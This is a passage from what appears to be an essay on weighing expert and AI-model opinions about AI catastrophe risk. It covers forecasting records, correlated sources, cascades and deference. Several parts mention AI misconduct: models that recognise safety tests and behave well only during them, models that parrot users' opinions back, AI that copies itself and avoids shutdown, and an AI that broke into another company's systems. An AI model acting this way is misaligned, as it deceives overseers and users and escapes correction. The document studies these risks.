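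The lack of correlation in the tournament is also inconclusive. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the result can't rule out that accuracy about AI in particular goes with better judgement about its risks. Those few questions are also weak evidence that the experts had a better picture of AI progress than the superforecasters, because the same improvement in language models probably lay behind all four AI results. If the four amount to a single surprise, the ratio in the experts' favour is only somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in the last column of the table gives about 65 to 1, but that figure is valid only if the results were independent.

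A group that always predicts faster progress will also have an excellent record while progress is fast, whether or not it understands why. Readers can check for understanding by looking for cases where a forecaster correctly expected something to go slowly. Todd's forecast that most of the economy would carry on much as normal is a small example.

Trusting the forecasters with the best early records can also make everyone less accurate. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated a community of researchers estimating how often a coin lands heads. They toss it themselves and can see how well each of the others has predicted past tosses. When they gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records, they ended up less accurate on average than researchers who relied only on their own tosses. Some early leaders had been lucky, and others adopted their mistakes. Everyone's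 views then became so similar that the records no longer showed who was best. The researchers did much better when they waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. The model is much simpler than real science, but forecasts about advanced AI have had far fewer than 50 independent tests.

Waiting won't help us judge whose estimate of extinction risk is better, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost as compatible with the experts' 3% as with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The probability of survival is 97% on the experts' estimate and 99.62% on the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of 1.03. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible would then give the superforecasters' a 51% chance of being the better one.

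### What a track record can still show

A forecasting record is most useful for checking the reasons behind a person's view of the risk. Some people, including many of the superforecasters McCluskey met, felt safe because they thought AI was mostly hype or would soon stall. Most of the evidence for that belief has fallen away over the past two years. Others felt safe because they expected governments to react in time or machines to stay under control, and benchmark scores are hardly evidence for or against those beliefs. Someone who in 2022 predicted both rapid progress and doom has so far earned credit only for the prediction of progress.

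The results on the speed of AI progress support checking a forecast against the recent trend and the median of a group before relying on whoever was most accurate in a given year. They also give little reason to trust a whole profession permanently. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts expected.

AI systems now make forecasts too, and one won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. They can build up a record faster than people can, because developers can restrict them to data available on some past date and test them on what happened afterwards. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers now need to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary ones. Past events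 include no AI catastrophe, so these tests can't show how well AI systems would forecast one, and human track records have the same limit.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In the follow-up project, participants forecast something more closely related to danger, whether an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

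## Why one source is not enough, and when many count as one

Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe, so readers can't look up who judges it best. Many people pick someone they trust, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Jensen Huang, and adopt that person's view. Consulting several people is usually better, but if they copy one another or share the same evidence, readers may learn little more from them than from one person.

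### The case against a single source

The argument has three premises:

1. Readers who can't judge AI risk alone usually can't tell who judges it best.
2. Even the best source is sometimes wrong.
3. People who listen to only one source are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

Picking the best source takes much of the judgement that the reader lacks. Someone who prefers Hinton to Yann LeCun because Hinton's arguments seem better has already judged the arguments. Their prizes don't settle which of them to trust. You can find a good plumber without knowing any plumbing because you can see whether the leak has stopped, but readers can't yet check most predictions about AI risk that way.

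Good sources also make large mistakes. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and Benjamin Todd, who follows AI closely, greatly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

Someone with one watch may not find out that it is slow until they miss a train, but if they had a second watch, they could see that the two disagree and know to check. In the same way, anyone who relied only on Hinton in 2016 had no warning that his forecast was shaky, but talking to one radiologist could have given them one.

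### What an average gains

When several people forecast the same number, a simple identity links the error of their average to their individual errors:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. Suppose three people predict that an AI model will score 20, 40 and 60 on a test, and it scores 50. Their squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. Their mean forecast is 40, which has a squared error of 100. The forecasts are 20, 0 and 20 away from that mean, so their variance is 266.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, the squared error of the mean forecast.

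Because a variance can't be negative, the average does at least as well as you could expect from picking one forecaster at random, but it doesn't always beat the best forecaster. Here it only ties with the people who said 40 and 60. If the model had scored 60, the person who said 60 would have been right and the average would have been 20 points off. The identity also holds for probabilities and Brier scores.

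Readers often choose famous sources, but Philip Tetlock found that famous experts tended to forecast less accurately than lesser-known ones.

Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes. Suppose a fourth person in the example predicts 100, which is 50 points too high. The average rises to 55, and its squared error falls from 100 to 25, because most of the others had guessed too low. If the fourth person had predicted 0, which is also 50 points off, the squared error would have risen to 400.

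People who talk to one another may start making the same mistakes. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), predictions become more alike when people can see each other's predictions, and the group can become less accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites the same research as finding that social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate.

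### Do followers add anything?

Goldman asks us to imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that if you have already taken the guru's opinion into account, learning that a thousand followers agree should not change your mind at all. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four are repeating it uncritically.

He supports this with likelihood ratios. When a leader and a second person both endorse a claim, their combined ratio is the leader's own ratio multiplied by this one:

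(chance that the second person agrees with the leader if the claim is true) / (chance that the second person agrees with the leader if the claim is false)

A second person adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio of these two probabilities is 1 and the follower adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who repeats only 80% or 40% of what the leader says, as long as they are no more likely to repeat true claims than false ones.

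Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a leader would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The table shows how probable the claim becomes after a second person agrees.

| How the second person reached their view | Combined likelihood ratio | Your credence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the leader | 4 | 31% |
| Checked the leader's reasoning, in a way that catches half of all mistakes | 8 | 47% |
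| Judged separate evidence, as reliably as the leader | 16 | 64% |

Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if the small group's members are more reliable and more independent. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not think a novice should side with the creationists.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) rejects the principle that people who depend entirely on someone else's opinion add nothing, and offers a qualified defence of counting experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with a weather forecast. Suppose several sensible people believe a meteorologist's forecast because they know the meteorologist is usually right. They may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves. Learning that they trust this meteorologist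 therefore gives you more reason to trust the forecast, even though none of them has checked it independently.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett offers a test that makes sense of both views. An extra opinion counts only if you couldn't have predicted it from the opinions you already had. He imagines a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad would have copied anyone, you learn nothing new from his answer. If he first considered whether Beth was good at logic, and you didn't know what he had decided, you learn from his copying that he trusts her. Once you know that he trusts her, you have the same reason to believe Beth whether or not he copies her answer.

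By this test, Coady's point matters most for little-known experts. If a respected computer scientist defers to an obscure researcher on AI risk, you learn something about the researcher. You learn little when a politician quotes Hinton, because you already knew many people think highly of him.

People can also fail Barnett's test without copying anyone. He imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut and one person, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is male is only about 50%. The millions count as one source, even if they have never met, because they all use the same method and anyone could have predicted that they would agree.

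### How many sources is a group worth?

Most groups are somewhere between total dependence and total independence. Statisticians often describe such a group by its *effective number of sources*, meaning how many fully independent sources would be worth as much. If *n* is the number of sources and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the variance of an average to show that a group of sources with correlated errors does only as well as a smaller group of independent sources. If each source's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent sources has an error variance of *v*/*n*. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation *ρ*, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated.

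| Number of sources | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 20 sources are worth about 3 independent ones, and adding another 980 raises that only to 3.3. The effective number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation, however many sources you add. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains the limit by dividing each expert's error into an individual part and a shared part. Adding experts shrinks the individual part of the group's error but leaves the shared part unchanged. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out upper limits of this kind and described them as "remarkably low".

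The correlation that matters is between people's errors, not their opinions. Two people who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly five times out of six will agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met, because both are usually right. So agreement alone doesn't prove that people depend on one another. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors about AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer. Any value of *ρ* is a guess, though the table shows that even a modest value makes a large difference.

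The effective number also doesn't measure how often a group's majority is right. Suppose 1,000 people are each right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. On 30% of questions they all copy one person, and on the rest they judge separately. The correlation between their answers is 0.3, so their effective number is 3.3. But their majority is right about 91% of the time, compared with 78% for three independent people, because it is almost never wrong when they judge separately.

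In this example, a split vote is better evidence than a unanimous one. If all 1,000 people agree, they must have copied, and their answer is only 70% likely to be right. If they split 700 to 300, they judged separately, and the majority is almost certainly right. People can all agree on an easy question, such as whether the earth is round, without copying, but when they all agree on something as uncertain as AI risk, it is worth asking how they came to agree.

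### Letters, companies and communities

Each signature on the July 2026 letter from AI company staff helps show how common their opinion is. The number of signatures is much weaker evidence that the opinion is right, because the signatories read the same research, use similar models and know many of the same people.

Staff at one company have even more in common, including their managers, shares and unreleased models. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 between two people at the same company and 0.2 between people at different companies, a thousand employees of one company count as 2 independent sources. One employee from each of four companies counts as 2.5, and a thousand from each count as 3.6. A journalist who has interviewed two people at Anthropic would learn more from someone at Google DeepMind than from a third person at Anthropic.

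Evidence may be very good even when several sources rely on it. Anthropic's staff, for example, may know something important about its models. But if ten of them describe the same test result, they are still giving us only one piece of evidence.

People in an intellectual community can all apply the same method, like Barnett's chicken experts. Field found two worldviews among the AI experts she surveyed, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If an expert's answers about risk follow mostly from one of these worldviews, asking another hundred people who share it will add little. Profession may be a poor guide to which worldview an expert holds, since the LEAP survey found few differences between professions. Choosing one thoughtful person who sees AI as a tool and one who sees it as an agent would be better than choosing an economist and a computer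 scientist who both see it as a tool.

The same discount applies to sceptics, and an article that quotes three of them may contain only one argument. Sandra Wachter, Gary Marcus and Philip Ball all responded to talk of extinction in 2026 by pointing to the harms AI already does. They count as three sources if they reached that view from separate evidence, but as closer to one if they took it from one another or from the same few articles.

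Readers can often find out whether sources are independent by tracing their claims back to where they started. Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei both pointed to the Hugging Face hack, so their warnings partly rest on one event. It also helps to ask what each person knows that the others don't. Goldman rejects assuming that experts are independent until we learn otherwise, because people in the same field usually share some influences even if they have never influenced each other.

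### Information cascades

People can copy one another even when each is thinking carefully. In an *information cascade*, people speak in turn, and each can hear what the earlier speakers concluded but not why. After a while, it becomes reasonable for the next speaker to ignore their own evidence and agree with the others.

*An Information Cascade* (2010) illustrates this with students drawing marbles. Suppose two thirds of the marbles in a jar are one colour, either red or blue, and the students have to guess which. Each draws a marble, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces a guess. If the first two students both say "blue", the third should say "blue" even after drawing a red marble, because two blue marbles outweigh one red. Every later student is in the same position, so a hundred guesses of "blue" are no more evidence than the first two.

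The group settles on the wrong colour one time in five because most of the students' evidence never reaches the others. If the students showed their marbles instead of announcing guesses, the majority colour among the 101 marbles would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Public estimates of AI risk could spread in the same way. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Hinton and Neel Nanda, one after another, gave or defended estimates of at least 10% for the chance of extinction. Each may have reached that figure independently years earlier, and 10% is a round number that many people would choose anyway. But someone who hears only the figures can't tell whether all three people made their own judgements or two of them repeated the first.

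A cascade is easier to prevent than to detect. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, the private forecasts made before the debate are better for counting opinions, though the arguments that followed may be more useful for understanding why people disagree. Speakers can also help by saying what they think of the evidence they have seen themselves and, separately, how much other people's opinions have influenced them.

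A student who announced the colour of their own marble after two guesses for the other colour would probably be wrong, but would give everyone after them real evidence. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of explanations in which irrational members like such a student make a group more rational, and argue that it is more useful to think of cascades in terms of cooperation in the search for knowledge. Even students who just follow the earlier guesses are right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who looks at a single marble. The harm comes when an outsider treats a hundred guesses as evidence from a hundred marbles.

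### When one source really is better

If you have good reason to think that one source is better than the others, you should give it more weight, but you usually shouldn't ignore the rest. Suppose your best source has a typical error of 5 points, another has a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent. A simple average of the two has a typical error of about 5.6, which is worse than the best source alone. Giving the better source 80% of the weight reduces the error to about 4.5, which is better than either the simple average or the best source alone.

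However, if the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker source would be zero, because it would mostly repeat the better source's mistakes and add its own. An amateur who has read all of Hinton's interviews is therefore no use as a check on him.

Economists have also found a case for relying on one source. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) considers someone who knows how good each source is but not how the sources depend on one another. If there are two possible actions and two possible states of the world, and this person wants the best result they can guarantee whatever that dependence is, they should use one source and ignore the others. A minister deciding whether to block an AI system that is either safe or dangerous might seem to be in this position.

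But the result assumes that the minister already knows how good each adviser is, and readers don't know this about people who estimate AI risk. It also guards against the worst case, in which sources depend on each other in the most harmful way possible, and most people's sources aren't dependent in that way. For more complicated decisions, de Oliveira and colleagues find that the safest strategy does combine several sources, but only up to a number that depends on the decision.

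### False balance

Giving weak and strong views equal time creates *false balance*. A programme that pairs an evolutionary scientist with a creationist suggests that experts are evenly divided when they are not.

False balance is harder to spot in the AI debate because experts really do disagree about catastrophe, but pairing the extremes can still mislead people. A broadcaster might invite Huang, who says there is a 0% chance that AI will end the world by 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Viewers who averaged the two views would estimate the risk at about 50%, but the median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey said 10%. The two guests are also answering different questions, so their average has no clear meaning.

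Other claims don't need equal time. Someone who still says that language models can't do serious mathematics is out of date, and deserves less attention on that point than someone who has looked at the recent results. The same person may still have a good argument about how governments will respond, so it is better to allot time by claim than by person.

### An official report as the single source

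Readers who want one source might choose an official summary of the research. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 30 writers and guidance from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Outside specialists review early drafts. A later draft goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The senior advisers included both Hinton and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan. The writers have full discretion over the content and incorporate reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so no company or government can veto a finding.

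This process should catch many factual mistakes, but it can't settle disagreements about the future. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view or which view to adopt. The 2026 edition also has a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that supported it.

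A source's choice of topics can also mislead readers. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition left these out to focus on risks from the most advanced AI, partly because a United Nations panel was covering broader concerns. Someone who read only the 2026 edition could wrongly conclude that people had stopped worrying about bias in AI.

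A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, and reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person more than three hours.

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, also has a viewpoint. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and sets out his own concerns in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" that would endanger humanity's whole future. His viewpoint is a reason to read a well-informed sceptic too, but it doesn't make the report wrong. Anyone who knows enough about AI risk to chair the report would probably have an opinion on it.

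Reading a second official report may add less than it seems to. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations panel, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report to describe expert opinion on loss of control. That report's 2026 edition uses forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys. Anyone who counts these as separate sources will count some of the same evidence and judgements more than once.

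Official reports can also seem to disagree because they define terms differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They meant AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In September, the United Nations panel examined the Hugging Face hack, and Bengio said that the three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together in a real system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel was using a broader definition, in which loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

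### An AI model as the single source

Many people now put such questions to an AI model. It can summarise both sides in seconds and was trained on far more text than any person has read, but the company that built it has a stake in the answer.

The model may also repeat the user's opinion. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander writes that an AI model asked for its view will at best decline to give one, and at worst work out the user's opinion from earlier chats and "parrot it back". A model that does this is like one of Goldman's followers, with the user as the guru. Asking it the same question from the opposite point of view is a quick check.

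AI systems built for forecasting do give opinions. Alexander asked two of them how likely the US rate of colds and similar infections was to halve by 2040. Their answers were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The 7% forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

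The evidence that these systems forecast well comes mostly from short-term questions, such as those in the Metaculus Cup, which covers about four months. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, the two systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He rejected those answers because he thought the question was too unlike the ones they had been tested on. He also admitted that his movement was spending money and effort on such a treaty, and that he was refusing to trust the systems the first time their answers seriously conflicted with his views.

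Consulting several companies' models helps less than you might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the mistakes AI models made when choosing the better of two answers. Five openly available models, each given two kinds of instructions, produced ten sets of judgements that counted as about 3.5 independent judges. On a set of 400 pairs, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92% of the time on average, but they tended to err on the same pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

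Models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker, openly available ones raised that to 3.8. Independence is useful but doesn't replace accuracy, since the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still had the most accurate majority, at 93%, compared with 92% for the mixed group.

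Shared errors matter most when every model agrees. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In the simulation, this rose to about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and about one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. A user who saw 14 identical answers could not tell from the answers alone that they were wrong.

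Neither experiment tested whether AI models favour the companies that made them. A model could do so because its developers trained it to, or because it learned from documents the company wrote. A reader can roughly check for this by describing a safety incident to several models, then swapping the companies' names and asking again. If Anthropic's model judges the same conduct more leniently when Anthropic is responsible, and OpenAI's model does so when OpenAI is responsible, both are probably favouring their makers. If all the models give the same verdict each time, that is some evidence against favouritism towards any one company, but they could still share a bias towards the AI industry, since all their makers belong to it.

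## Deferring to others or judging the arguments yourself

After hearing several people on AI risk, you have to decide how much your own opinion should count. *Deference* means adopting a view because someone else holds it, rather than because their reasons convince you. Most of us defer to a dentist about our teeth but to nobody about how to vote, and it isn't obvious which case is more like AI risk.

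The hard cases are arguments that you can follow but can't fully check. Suppose someone argues that passing a safety test will be weak evidence that an AI model is safe, because future models will recognise the tests and may behave well only during them. The logic is easy to follow, but few readers can judge whether future models will recognise the tests, since that depends on how well developers can disguise them. Suppose also that two equally qualified specialists, Adam and Beatrice, have studied the same results. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that future models will recognise the tests, Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance, and you find Adam more convincing.

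### Epistemic modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) would have you say about 60%. Lewis's strong version of epistemic modesty means adopting the view that an idealised group of experts would agree on. Your opinion counts no more than anyone else's who is equally well placed to judge, and if you are an amateur it counts for almost nothing.

In Lewis's original example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only these figures, and that the two are equally reliable, has no reason to favour either and should take the average, 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too. Adam might object that this ignores what he noticed about the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects everything he noticed, so shifting the average towards it would count the same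 evidence twice.

Lewis responds to the common objection that experts are biased by asking, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts economists' views, it may distort amateurs' views too, and the economists still know more economics. Someone who dismisses AI researchers because they benefit when AI seems important also needs a reason to think that their own judgement is more accurate than the researchers'.

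Lewis associates the opposing view with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis says this view holds only if apparent experts do badly on a fairly large number of subjects and sensible outsiders can tell which subjects those are. Recent AI progress is evidence that experts can do badly, since most AI researchers greatly underestimated it. But it doesn't show that outsiders can reliably spot such cases in advance. Lewis thinks the people he has seen praised as good contrarians are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not.

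Few philosophers who study disagreement accept such a strong version of modesty, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis responds by exempting modesty from its own rule, a solution he admits is inelegant.

For AI risk, choosing the experts is a bigger problem. Someone in the early 1940s who asked explosives experts whether a vastly more powerful bomb was coming would probably have heard "no", while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said "yes". In a 2018 discussion, Lewis and Habryka agreed that identifying the right experts is hard, and Lewis warned that people can adjust their definition of an expert until it gives the answer they wanted. A modest reader will be very worried about AI if they defer to safety researchers but not if they defer to superforecasters, and they need something besides modesty to choose between the two groups.

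### When equally able people disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. *Conciliationists* think that peers who disagree should move towards each other. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes a version of this view that gives a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Adam Elga defends this version, and David Christensen finds it appealing. It works well in simple cases. If two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and see different winners, neither should be confident about who won.

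Kelly thinks the equal weight view is wrong in general because it is based only on the opinions, not on the evidence they came from. Suppose Adam read the test results correctly and Beatrice misread them. Under that view, both of them should say 60%, just as they should if Adam had made the mistake.

He also imagines a machine that signals rain and is right 70% of the time, about as often as he and his peers are. He would treat its signal as one clue among many. A peer's forecast is no more reliable than the machine, so it would be odd to let that forecast override all the other clues.

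On Kelly's view, what you should believe depends on all your evidence, including what other people think, so even someone who is right can't ignore everyone else. For example, a mathematician who finds a correct proof should become less confident in it if one colleague after another independently rejects it.

This gives Adam a reason to stay above 60% if he read the results correctly, but it doesn't give you one, because you can't tell which of them misread the results. So an amateur who accepts Kelly's view will usually end up close to where a conciliationist would.

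### Is critical thinking responsible?

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Michael Huemer (2005) argues that people who want true beliefs usually shouldn't follow teachers' common advice to examine the evidence on controversial issues and make up their own minds. If the experts agree, he says, you should believe them, because when you disagree with them, you are more likely to be wrong than they are. If the experts disagree with each other, you should suspend judgement, because they know more than you and have spent longer on the subject, so you are unlikely to do better.

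In his example, a student tells a philosophy professor that careful study has led him to settle a long-running dispute about the nature of morality. Hardly any professor would adopt the student's conclusion on that basis. But if professors don't trust the student's critical thinking, it is hard to see why they tell the student to rely on it.

You could also ask the experts and then examine the evidence yourself. Huemer objects that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. Since an amateur's impression should count for very little anyway, he thinks the possible gain isn't worth that risk.

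Huemer would advise suspending judgement in the case of Adam and Beatrice, and on AI catastrophe in general. But you can still learn something from specialists without deciding which of them is right. If the two most reliable people you can find say 80% and 40%, you have good reason to reject a claim of 1%. Huemer's method also requires you to know who the experts are, and working that out takes some critical thinking.

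Huemer allows an exception for subjects that aren't very difficult but where many experts haven't seriously tried to weigh the arguments, perhaps because of bias. Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of this. Even then, he says, you need evidence that ordinary people are less biased than the experts. Readers who already favour a side on AI risk would find that hard to show.

### Arguments and authority

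Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that an expert's authority matters because it suggests that good evidence exists somewhere, and that once you fully understand that evidence, the expert's reputation adds little. In the same way, a restaurant's reputation helps you judge the food until you have eaten there, and is much less useful afterward.

He says this claim holds only if you have enough technical knowledge to judge the argument. Even then, a good expert is more likely than you to know of evidence against it, and some steps may rest on intuitions that take decades to develop. He therefore gives some weight to authority even when he can follow the argument.

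In the example, you understand why a model that recognises tests could pass them without being safe, so it doesn't matter who first pointed this out. But you haven't seen Adam's reasons for saying 80% or Beatrice's for saying 40%, or couldn't interpret them if you had, so their expertise still matters on that premise.

Lewis suggests a compromise that fits this case well: "immodest only for the web of belief, but modest for the weights". You work out for yourself how the claims fit together, then rely on experts for how likely each one is. His example is astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it would need, but they weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it. A reader who had separated the two claims would have known to ask the rocket scientists about the second.

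### Why a good speaker can mislead a novice

Levy points out that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts who aren't also good at debating.

The Harvard audience survey shows that a talk can sway newcomers to a subject more than experts. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superhuman AI could cause extinction, then answered a moderator's counterarguments for another 35. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, 15 of the people who answered both before and after had known only a little about the topic. Nine of them raised their estimate of the risk, none lowered it, and their average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

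The newcomers may have learned more, since the experts had probably heard the arguments before. They may also have been less able to see the weak points, or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally skilled sceptic. If each group moved a long way towards its speaker's view, a newcomer's change of mind would be better evidence of who gave the talk than of the truth about AI.

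People who have studied the subject for longer can have the same trouble. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* is by someone whose doctoral research is on these risks, and who admits to switching views depending on what they are reading and so sees little reason to trust their current one. Readers who notice this in themselves should put less weight on how convincing the latest argument feels, and should read the best reply before changing their estimate much.

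### Independent impressions

An *independent impression* is what you would believe from the arguments alone. Lewis distinguishes it from your overall view, which also takes other people's opinions into account. In the example, your independent impression might be 75% and your overall view 60%.

Keeping your own impression separate from the view you reach after hearing others prevents double counting. Lewis imagines that Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and listens to nobody. Beatrice's impression is 40%, but she averages it with Adam's and reports 60%. Charlie's impression is also 40%. He averages it with the 80% and 60% he has heard and also reports 60%, which counts Adam's view twice because Beatrice's figure already includes it.

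| | Independent impression | Reported view | Share of the weight in the average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80% | 80% | 6/9 |
| Beatrice | 40% | 60% | 2/9 |
| Charlie | 40% | 60% | 1/9 |
| Average | 53% | 67% | |

A journalist who averages the three reports gets 67%, although the average impression is only 53%. Adam listened to nobody, but his opinion gets two thirds of the weight in the journalist's figure because Beatrice and Charlie also included it in their reports. Charlie, who listened to everyone, has the least influence.

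Geoffrey Hinton's estimates show why it matters whether a figure already takes other experts' views into account. In September 2026 he said that putting the chance of extinction above 10% was not unreasonable. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page that Yudkowsky and Soares published alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. The two figures are compatible if the lower one allows for colleagues who are less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares have an obvious reason to prefer the higher figure, but it is also the right one to use if you plan to take those colleagues' opinions into account yourself, because using the lower one would count them twice.

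Lewis recommends telling other people your independent impression and using your overall view to make decisions. Keeping the two separate lets researchers pursue unpopular ideas without overestimating their chances of success. If everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own models but thinks that if he became dictator, he should follow the consensus of his profession.

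### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute held one with 22 people after its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. In the discussion, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, humanity would number less than a million or have a tiny economy.

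| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 subject experts | 11 subject experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

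The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but the arguments may have caused little of that drop. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The cruxes that the groups found had little power to change minds, partly because a crux is useful only if people don't already expect its answer. If you are consistent, your estimate today equals the average of your possible later estimates, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of a finding by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, so without it their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. They were therefore 99% sure that this question would hardly change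 their minds.

Even so, it was among the best cruxes the groups found. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mostly about progress in alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. An answer that satisfied one side might therefore not change the other's mind.

The Hugging Face hack is closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, though an AI breaking into another company's systems is not the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown. Nobody seems to have asked the 22 people again since the hack, so it isn't known whether it would have changed their views.

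### What explains the remaining gap

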